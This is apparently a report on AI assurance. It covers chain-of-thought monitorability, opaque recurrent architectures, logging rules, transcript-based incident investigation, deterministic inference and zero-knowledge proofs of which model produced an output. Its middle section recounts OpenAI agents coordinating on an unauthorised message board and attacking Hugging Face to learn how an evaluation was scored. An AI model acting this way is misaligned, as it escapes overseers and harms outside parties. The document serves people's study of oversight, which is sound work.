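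Capability and architecture are also hard to separate as causes, because looping is meant to increase capability. If loops help a model solve harder problems within a single pass, they make it more capable, and it writes less as a result. Pachocki and the critics could then both be partly right. A developer choosing a design can usefully compare a looped model with one that has no loops but solves equally hard problems when allowed to write. If both are equally difficult to monitor, giving up loops has no monitoring benefit.

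People disagree most about what happens next. Forkast reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, warned that scaling up opaque recurrence could destroy chain-of-thought monitorability. His warning concerns much heavier use of the technique, so it is compatible with Astra using a limited number of loops.

### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined four influences:

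- pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text
- architecture
- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results
- training on text that other models have written

The researchers measured no-CoT capability and controllability as proxies for monitorability. Controllability is how well a model can control what appears in its own chain of thought, for instance when someone instructs it to reason in a particular way. A high score on either measure suggests that a model is harder to monitor, because a model with high no-CoT capability can do more without leaving a written trace, and one with high controllability could in principle make its written reasoning less revealing.

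Better text prediction and "some architectural changes" improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that its models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as it scales the models to be more intelligent.

In September, Pachocki, a senior author of the study, had said that monitoring would become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. The study supports this, since three of the four influences have nothing to do with architecture. But it also qualifies his position by confirming that some changes of architecture increase what a model can do silently, as the critics feared. This does not show that loops explain Astra's fall, because their effect may be small compared with the other influences.

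The finding on controllability is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly poor at controlling their chains of thought, and that they became worse at it with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. By November, the company had found that reinforcement learning can make models better at it. The two results may come from different models or different kinds of training. Either way, developers could not treat the March result as a lasting safeguard.

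OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. They measure what a model can do, but a monitor depends on what the model actually does. A model that could solve a 20-minute problem silently may still write out its working, and usually has no reason not to. Even so, the safety argument that a model *cannot* plan something harmful without writing it down weakens as models become able to do more without a chain of thought.

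### Better prediction and less need to write

Avoiding loops would only partly protect monitoring if ordinary improvements in training also reduce the need for written reasoning. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that they do. It finds a strong correlation between the no-CoT capability of a finished model and the perplexity of its base model, which has been through pretraining only. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

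The link has a plausible explanation. Suppose a training text gives a sum followed immediately by its answer. A model that assigns the right answer a 20 per cent probability has a perplexity of 5 on that token, while one that assigns it 80 per cent has a perplexity of 1.25. The second model has in effect done the sum within a single pass. Much human writing leaves out the working in this way, so training a model to predict it rewards silent reasoning.

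Some of the figures are second-hand, from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The evidence includes 25 openly available models. An internal OpenAI model has an estimated time horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without chain of thought, and the trend would reach an hour in 2027.

Measuring this from outside a company is awkward because users cannot always turn off a model's reasoning. The analysis excluded any of Anthropic's Claude models that reasoned on more than a tenth of the questions. For the remaining Claude models, it marked an answer wrong whenever the model had reasoned first, which would make them look slightly less capable than they are.

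The correlation does not prove that lower perplexity causes higher no-CoT capability. Newer models also tend to be larger, use better data, and receive more training of every kind, and any of these could improve both measures.

The same analysis is relevant to Astra's loops. According to Barlark's summary, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations higher on one benchmark than its perplexity would predict, and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 higher on another. These deviations appear when the trend line excludes Astra. OpenAI's line includes Astra, which makes the model look normal.

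Leaving Astra out of the fit is the better way to test whether it is unusual, because a fitted line shifts towards every point it includes, especially those at the ends. With six models evenly spaced along the perplexity scale, including the last one in an ordinary straight-line fit roughly halves its apparent distance from the line.

The sizes of these deviations are uncertain because the standard deviations were estimated from a handful of models and each deviation comes from a single benchmark. But they suggest that better text prediction alone does not account for what Astra can do silently. Looping, contamination and changes in later training are obvious possible explanations for the rest.

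If perplexity is the main cause, preserving written reasoning would require a much larger sacrifice than the critics of looping assumed. A company can reject one architecture and look for another, but lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, and a company that stopped doing it would give up much of the progress it hoped to make. By Barlark's account, the post accepts this. It argues that halting the growth of no-CoT capability would probably mean halting improvements in perplexity, and that even this might not be enough, since architecture can raise no-CoT capability separately. The post asks only that all the leading companies publish how perplexity relates to no-CoT capability in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

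### Did monitoring limit Astra's design?

OpenAI says it limited looping in Astra to preserve legible reasoning. If that is accurate, Astra would be a rare case of a frontier developer restricting an architecture for the sake of an assurance tool.

The evidence for this is thin, though. OpenAI gave the explanation only after critics had objected. It also had ordinary reasons to limit looping, which adds delay and memory use. A design-stage record showing that OpenAI rejected a version with more loops because of its effect on monitoring would be much stronger evidence.

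Any limit OpenAI set applied to depth, and monitorability still fell substantially. OpenAI went ahead with the release and responded to the fall by adding more monitoring and looking for other tools. According to draganover, Anthropic is also discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. So far, developers have mostly adapted their assurance tools to the models they wanted to build.

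### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma has the same underlying transformer as an ordinary Google model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, but it generates text by starting with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and repeatedly revising them all together. At each step it predicts a token for every position, keeps the high-confidence predictions, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It takes up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. For longer text, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

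Along with the tokens on the canvas, the model passes a list of numbers for each position, called a self-conditioning vector, from one step to the next. The vector is an average of the numbers that represent each possible token, weighted by the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60 per cent and "Lyon" 40 per cent, the vector combines the numbers for both cities in those proportions, even though the canvas can show only one of them.

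A monitor that reads only the text would miss this, so Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to measure how transparent the model is. They first measured its opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read its intermediate states | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 |

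The last two rows give the ratios of 1.1 and 28.6 mentioned earlier. The higher ratio applies when DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, it would be roughly seven to ten times as deep as its ordinary counterpart. That is still well above the factor of two that Pachocki gave for Astra, so much depends on whether people can read the intermediate states.

### Testing the intermediate steps

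To find out, the team restricted what the vectors could carry. In one version, each vector kept only the eight most likely tokens for its position, with the remaining probability spread evenly over all the others. In another, it kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3 per cent. DiffusionGemma did as well as before in both versions on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so its performance on these tests did not depend on whatever else the vectors had contained.

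The team then examined the surviving tokens, using 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Under the 3 per cent rule, most were guesses at the final text, either matching a word that eventually appeared in or near that position or having a similar meaning. The eight-token version kept many more tokens that made no obvious sense. By the later steps, the model often assigns nearly all the probability to its first choice, so the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

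This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma did little hidden reasoning between steps. The evidence is incomplete because the restricted vectors still carried the exact probability of each token they kept. A person might read "Paris" and "Lyon" without knowing whether a 60 to 40 split between them affected the model differently from a 70 to 30 split.

The result also reveals a disagreement about how to classify such designs. Engels and colleagues count the intermediate states as readable because they passed a test. Redwood's definition of natural language excludes blends of several tokens, so DiffusionGemma would presumably receive the higher depth however well it did in later tests. Redwood's approach warns developers before they spend money on training, but it might lead them to reject a model that would have turned out to be transparent.

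The team also adapted OpenAI's monitorability evaluations and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. These evaluations provide the most direct evidence because they test what a monitor can learn from the text and do not rely on a judgement about the vectors.

Understanding how the model arrives at its text is harder. In an ordinary transformer, earlier words can influence later ones but not the reverse. On DiffusionGemma's canvas, every position can affect every other, so the model could produce a conclusion first and then fill in the steps that lead to it. Engels and colleagues found early evidence of such out-of-order reasoning. Someone reading the finished explanation from top to bottom may therefore be wrong about which part came first. This applies only within a canvas, because the model doesn't change a canvas after finishing it.

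Engels and colleagues warn against assuming their findings apply to later designs. DiffusionGemma calculates its vectors from the representations of real tokens, which pushes the vectors towards being readable by people. That advantage might be lost in a model that passes on information differently, or in one trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning based only on whether its final answers were right. The researchers want developers to repeat the tests on each new model.

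DiffusionGemma does not show that assurance limited a design choice. Its readable vectors serve an ordinary engineering purpose by giving each step the model's previous guesses, so they probably suited the assurance tools by luck. The measurements were also favourable, so they gave Google DeepMind no reason to change anything. A harder case would be a developer deciding whether to release a model that worked well but failed these tests.

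## What must a system record, and must its runs be repeatable?

After an accident, investigators need to know what one system did on one occasion, but evaluations, proofs and readable reasoning mostly provide evidence about how a system behaves in general. Keeping an automatic log usually requires only modest changes to the software around a model, whereas making a language model's runs exactly repeatable slows it down by a third or more. Proving cryptographically which model produced an output can take minutes for a calculation that the model completes in a fraction of a second.

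### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that such systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to:

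- identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitor the system after it goes on sale
- monitor its operation while an organisation is using it

Article 12 mostly leaves companies to work out which events serve these purposes. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

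To comply, a face-matching program that only returned names would have to treat each use as a session with a beginning and an end, label each version of the database, and require reviewers to sign in so that it could record who confirmed each match. The neural network that compares the faces could stay the same.

Some of the preparation has to happen before training. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the data behind it. A developer who did not assign identifiers at the time may be unable to trace the behaviour later.

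According to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, Article 26(6) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. The logging duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, postponed from August 2026 and August 2027.

Companies will look to technical standards for the details. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft. The related European standard, EN 18229-1, was still out for comment. Sources differ on when the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 will be published. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*,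 a German project page, numbers it as a 2026 standard, while iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry for an earlier draft, lists June 2027. The later date would give companies less than six months before the first duties apply.

EN 18229-1 may matter more legally, because its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard, and companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or surroundings. A company would need a way to detect both.

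*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs will not be enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, for example when nobody is sure who is responsible for a decision. A log of inputs, outputs and tool calls could show that a manager approved a rejected loan application but not whether the manager had looked at the evidence. Recording that would require a different approval screen and would mean watching employees more closely.

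### The recorder in a self-driving car

Regulators' requirements for cars are much more detailed. UN Regulation 157, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Each car with such a system must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which records certain events. The table shows some of them.

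| Event | What the car must tell apart |
|---|---|
| The driver turns the system off | Using the off switch, steering, accelerating or braking |
| The system asks the driver to take over | A planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, or the driver braking, accelerating or indicating |
| A severe failure occurs | A fault in the lane keeping system or in the vehicle |
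| The car changes lane | The start, the end or an abandoned attempt |

Each entry must contain the event, the reason where there is one, the date, and the time to within one second. The software version in use must also be identifiable. If several events have the same time, the record must show their order.

Even definitions this detailed can be too broad. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2023) describes a correction that makes the entry for abandoned lane changes refer to the manoeuvre rather than the whole procedure, which begins when the car indicates. Without the correction, a car that indicated and then stayed in its lane might have recorded an abandoned lane change.

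A car that registered only "automation off" could not satisfy these rules. Cars must already make most of the distinctions they require, because the same regulation requires a car to respond differently to steering, braking and an unfastened seat belt. The recorder therefore mostly reuses signals that the driving system already produces.

Recording requires some new components. The memory must survive a crash, resist tampering and remain readable when the car's main power supply has failed. The car also has to keep a temporary record of recent lane changes, because it must store them permanently only if an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds.

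The recorder also affects when the car can drive itself, although it plays no part in the driving. The lane keeping system may switch on only if the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must immediately prompt the driver to take over.

The records need very little storage. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. Even at 100 bytes each, they would take up 250 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Where privacy law requires it, the regulation allows data retrieved after a crash to show only how many seconds before the crash each event happened, without the date, the time or anything that identifies the car or its owner.

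These entries can show whether the person or the system was driving and why control changed hands, but not why the system failed to notice a cyclist. Newer rules require more data. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. The regulations also require a data storage system (UN News, 2026). Official guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs adds measurements of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors around events such as collisions.

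One proposal for the new rules would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Because the images must start before the event, the car would have to record continuously and keep overwriting the oldest ones. For example, a hypothetical camera taking ten 200-kilobyte images a second would produce 28 megabytes per event. That is more than 100 times the space needed for six months of the simpler entries.

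The choice of trigger therefore greatly affects storage. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from two motor industry associations, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses if these vehicles must keep the data for months. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026) warns that excessive recording could raise cloud storage costs and overcomplicate vehicle architectures. The paper gives no figures, and CLEPA's members, who supply car parts, would benefit from lighter rules.

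### What an agent's transcript contains

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The natural record of its work is a transcript. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations, saves one for every attempt at a task. The transcript includes the instructions, every message to and from the model, every tool call and its result, and the final score. The log also records the model and its settings, the number of tokens used and any errors. Inspect's compact file format takes up about an eighth as much space as plain text.

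Inspect can produce this record only if the agent sends its requests through Inspect. To list the files in a folder, for example, the model writes a structured request naming the tool and the folder. Inspect runs the tool, records the request and the result, and adds both to the conversation before the model's next turn. If the agent started a separate program that contacted a model directly, Inspect would record only the output that program returned. Developers can use a "bridge" to redirect model requests from their existing agents through Inspect.

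These requirements affect the software around the model but not the model's layers. Still, a transcript can contain only what passes through that software in readable form. Agents that exchange internal numbers, like those described earlier, would leave gaps in the transcript, as would a model whose provider releases only a summary of its chain of thought.

### What 1,300 transcripts revealed about the Hugging Face attack

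The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested how much investigators can learn from such records. It began during a cybersecurity evaluation in which the agents were supposed to work separately. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

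The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, so the team could investigate motives as well as actions. The team concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. It also matched messages to the agents that had written and read them, which showed how some agents assigned work to others. With only a record of network traffic, the team could have seen the attack but learned little about the reasons for it.

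They could also estimate how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they judged that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent.

Several gaps remained:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the team that it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing power. The team worked out approximate times instead, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.
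- Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' containers, the isolated environments they worked in, had been reset.
- Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know why.
- The team could not run the main model involved, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

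The recorder in a lane keeping car would have filled two of these gaps, because it must record the time of each event and the reason whenever the system switches off. Both are easy to save as they happen. Investigators also need to be confident that neither people nor the system under investigation have altered the records.

Reading the transcripts was much harder than storing them. METR describes many as millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, all 1,300 would come to 2.6 billion tokens, or about ten gigabytes of text, which would fit on a memory stick. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them. The team therefore relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and METR expects that other errors remain.

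OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. It later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, which it had found by searching for agents that had used the message board. The second set led the team to expand and revise its report substantially. If a company labels every run consistently, it can assemble such a set more easily, and investigators can more easily check whether anything is missing.

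Confidentiality also limited what the public could learn. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased the others.

A log helps only after the event unless it is monitored in real time. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the chain-of-thought monitor on its deployed systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor was not running on the agents involved.

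### Why text is not a complete record

Henry also points out that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activations, and that saving everything a model computes would not be feasible. A rough calculation supports the second point. In a model with 60 layers and 8,192 values for each token, saving each layer's output at two bytes per value would take almost a megabyte per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. For 2.6 billion tokens, the activations would fill about 2.6 million gigabytes.

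Investigators do not need to save all this if they can feed the transcript back through the same weights and recalculate the activations for the passages that interest them. A developer who wants this option has to keep the exact weights and a working copy of the software, even for experimental models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

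METR wants future investigators to be able to run all the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Taylor and colleagues at the UK institute also recommend keeping logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. But the same model does not always give the same output for the same prompt.

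### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Repeated runs of a language model can differ partly by design. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can remove this variation by always choosing the most likely token, a setting called temperature zero, or by saving and reusing the random number generator's starting value, or "seed".

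Outputs can still differ at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

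The order of addition varies because a server processes requests from several users in batches. With a large batch, each core on the chip can compute its own sums from start to finish. With a small batch, there are too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. The rounding in the calculations for the same request can therefore differ depending on how many other people are using the service.

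The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that token can then differ too.

In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

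### The price of repeatable answers

The company solved the problem by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers (matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation) so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The architecture and weights did not change, but the software could no longer split the work in the fastest way for each batch.

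In a speed test, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention step. The best repeatable version took about 62 per cent longer than the ordinary software. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. The two teams used different tests, so progress may not explain all of the difference. With a 34 per cent slowdown, a company whose chips were fully used would need about a third more of them to serve the same customers.

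Developers may accept this slowdown for reasons unrelated to assurance. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another calculates how to adjust the model's weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, training can become unstable. Repeatable software can make their results match exactly, so its adoption alone would not show that investigators' needs had influenced the system's design.

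A different type of chip or a new software version can change the order of addition again, so the log has to record the chip type and software version. This method also repeats only the model's part of a run. If an agent searches the web again, it may find different pages. To repeat the agent's work exactly, the software has to save the result of every tool call and return it during the rerun instead of running the tool again.

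Replaying saved results works only while the agent does exactly what it did before. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent's decisions depended on messages from hundreds of others. If investigators removed one message to see whether it had mattered, an agent might try a command that had no saved result. The investigators would then need a working copy of the whole environment, including the other agents.

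For questions of this kind, access to the model matters more than exact repetition. An investigator can run a similar situation 100 times with and without the message and compare how often the agents attack. Random variation between runs is useful because it shows whether the attack was likely or a fluke. Exact repetition is more useful for checking a record, because anyone with the weights can then confirm that the model produces the text in the log.

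### Proving which model produced an answer

A company that does not want to give outsiders its weights can use zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced its answers. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can supply a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. If it secretly used a cheaper model, it could not produce a valid proof.

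Unlike formal verification, a proof of this kind covers a single run and does not establish any general property of the model, so a dangerous model could have a valid proof for every answer it gave.

The proofs use addition and multiplication on whole numbers, which wrap round at a large prime as hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. Neural networks normally use fractions, so the developer has to quantise the model, which means rounding its values to a fixed set of levels. With a scale of 100, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.52 becomes 152. Their product is 5,624, which represents 0.5624 at a scale of 10,000. The program then divides by 100 and rounds to 56 to return to the original scale, and the proof must also cover this step. Proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic is possible but takes many more steps.

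Matrix multiplication suits these proofs because checking a product takes less computation than calculating it. Suppose a company states that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this check takes about 200 million multiplications, compared with 550 billion for the standard way of calculating C. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of the same idea.

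Activation functions cause more difficulty. ReLU depends on whether a number is positive, but that has no direct meaning when numbers wrap round. If they wrap at 101, for instance, −1 and 100 are the same number. For every neuron, the prover has to break the value into binary digits to show which side of zero it is on. This makes ReLU awkward for this tool, although it is one of the easiest activation functions for formal verifiers.

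One solution is to replace the activation function with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. The simplest is z<sup>2</sup>, which was used in 2017 by SafetyNets, the method mentioned earlier for checking a remote computer. But squares grow very quickly, which makes deep networks hard to train. With nothing to shrink it, a value of 3 squared five times becomes about 1.9 million billion. A more complicated polynomial can closely imitate a function such as GELU over a limited range, but it may be badly wrong outside it.

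The other solution is a lookup table. If an activation function's input has 16 bits, there are only 65,536 possible values, so the developer can list the correct output for each in advance. The prover then shows that every pair of input and output in the run appears in the table. To do this, it can give each pair a number and use an identity between two sums. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the run used 2, 2 and 3. For a random number X,

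1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3) = 0/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3).

The left side has one term for each value the run used, and the right side has one term for each table entry, with the number of times the run used that entry as the numerator. If the run used a value that is not in the table, the two sides will almost never match.

With a lookup table, GELU takes about as much work to prove as ReLU, because the shape of the function no longer matters. The size of the table depends on the precision of the input, however, and a table for 32-bit inputs would need more than four billion entries. For the exponential function inside softmax, designers can avoid this by splitting the input into two parts, since e<sup>a+b</sup> = e<sup>a</sup> × e<sup>b</sup>, and using two tables of 65,536 entries each. Quantisation helps both by producing whole numbers and by keeping the tables small.

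### How long the proofs take

The table shows results for three proof systems.

| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for one pass through the model |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | About 150 seconds per token |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Under 25 seconds |

The teams used different hardware and measured different amounts of text, so the times do not show which system is fastest. The proofs can be small; those from zkLLM take up less than 200 kilobytes and reveal nothing about the weights.

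Even so, proving every answer would be impractical at these speeds. At 150 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take almost 42 hours to prove. Proving a finished text in one pass is more efficient, because a transformer can process all the text's tokens together. But many of the agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face case were millions of tokens long. Provers are improving quickly, so these times may soon be out of date.

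The company also has to decide whether to serve its customers the quantised model. If it proves the quantised version but serves the original, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers use, and the two may produce different text whenever two tokens are almost equally likely. Many developers already quantise their models to save memory, so part of the change would suit them, but they would still have to match the prover's rounding exactly.

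An auditor with access to the weights can use spot checks instead, which take less work. If a company used the wrong model for 1 per cent of its answers, an auditor who reran 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the wrong model. To recognise it, the auditor would need repeatable software, or a reliable way to tell differences caused by rounding from those caused by a different model.

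A cryptographic proof would probably have added little to METR's investigation. The team already believed the main model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Its main difficulties were missing activity, missing times and the amount of text to read. A company could also prove every answer it chose to disclose and leave out the others. Proofs are more useful to a customer who suspects a provider has substituted a cheaper model, or to a regulator checking whether the model in use is the one that passed its evaluations.

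## Should assurance requirements steer the design of frontier models?

Logs, repeatable software and cryptographic proofs mostly don't require changes to a model's architecture. Keeping a model's reasoning readable does restrict the choice of architecture, and the architectures that preserve it may be slower or more expensive to run than the alternatives. Researchers disagree about whether developers should accept these drawbacks. The answer depends heavily on how large they are, which nobody yet knows, and on whether competitors would accept them too.

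### The case for accepting a loss

No theory reliably predicts how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training, so developers have to check whether their safety methods have worked. Pachocki says this ability to check is, for now, arguably more important than the methods themselves, and he describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking. According to Gizmodo, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote after Astra's release that such monitoring "has no good substitute now".

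If they are right, a more efficient architecture may be worth less than its test scores suggest, because a developer who cannot show that the resulting model is safe may have to restrict its use. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, treats alignment (making a model behave as intended) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The two are hard to separate, since developers learn whether alignment has worked partly by monitoring.

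OpenAI has already given up substantial time and computing power for assurance. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

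Monitoring overhead can cancel out the savings from an opaque design. Suppose a new architecture cut the computing power needed to run a model from 100 units to 85, but made the model so hard to read that the monitoring overhead doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. The total would fall only from 120 units to 119.

Redwood Research's point about timing is another reason to act before an architecture is widely used. A company that changed its mind later would have to rewrite its training software, repeat months of training and withdraw a product that customers rely on.

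*Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, provides the broadest evidence that monitoring could be lost. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They concluded that today's oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning and storing memories in text. They identified more than twenty ways these properties could erode, and judged newer methods too immature to compensate.

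UK AISI adds that some of this loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties. A company might keep citing readable reasoning in its safety case after the reasoning had stopped being informative. The institute therefore wants risk assessments to forecast whether each property will last.

These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. In the report, "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, describes current oversight as "pretty decent".

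It is also uncertain how hard lost visibility would be to regain. A developer could always train another model that reasons in text. The harder part would be persuading customers to accept it if they had become used to a faster or more capable model.

### Rivals who refuse the cost

A developer who accepts a less efficient architecture may lose customers to one who does not. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each has a reason to switch to a less monitorable design if it expects the others to. The report concludes that the right response depends on the size of the "monitorability tax", meaning what developers give up to keep their models monitorable.

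The studies of looped transformers mentioned earlier reported using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A company that gave up these savings would need two to ten times as much computing power as a rival that kept them. OpenAI's monitoring overhead suggests that a leading company can accept an additional 20 per cent on its own, at least for a time and after a serious incident. A tenfold difference would be much harder to accept without rules that applied to every major competitor. The actual difference could be smaller, because a company can use a few loops and still keep long reasoning in text.

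Falling behind may also reduce safety. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, for example by finding and fixing security flaws. If only the less careful companies had the best models, defenders might have to depend on those companies. He adds that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

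A temporary agreement to avoid latent reasoning could backfire. If it collapsed after several years, companies could immediately apply all the computing power they had accumulated to the newly permitted designs. Capabilities might jump before anyone had developed tools to monitor those designs. Such an agreement would therefore need to fund research on monitoring the designs it excluded.

### Fixing today's tools in place

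A rule written around today's tools could outlast its usefulness. Linux did drop its ban on loops once the verifier could handle them, and the FDA found a way to approve planned changes to medical models. But the people who maintained the Linux verifier could also change the rule. A legislature might take years to amend a law requiring models to reason in writing, even if interpretability tools had made that requirement unnecessary.

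One answer is to include a condition for ending the rule. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asks developers to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, but only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Someone would still have to decide when interpretability methods had reached that level, perhaps by planting faults in models, as in the test proposed earlier for interpretable designs.

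A rule could instead specify how monitorable a model must be and leave the architecture to the developer. This would have worked well for DiffusionGemma, which looks very deep by one measure but proved about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model. But a developer would learn whether a model complied only after paying to train it.

### Causes that architecture cannot remove

Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Pachocki lists three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, none of which requires a new architecture:

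- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people or other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions.
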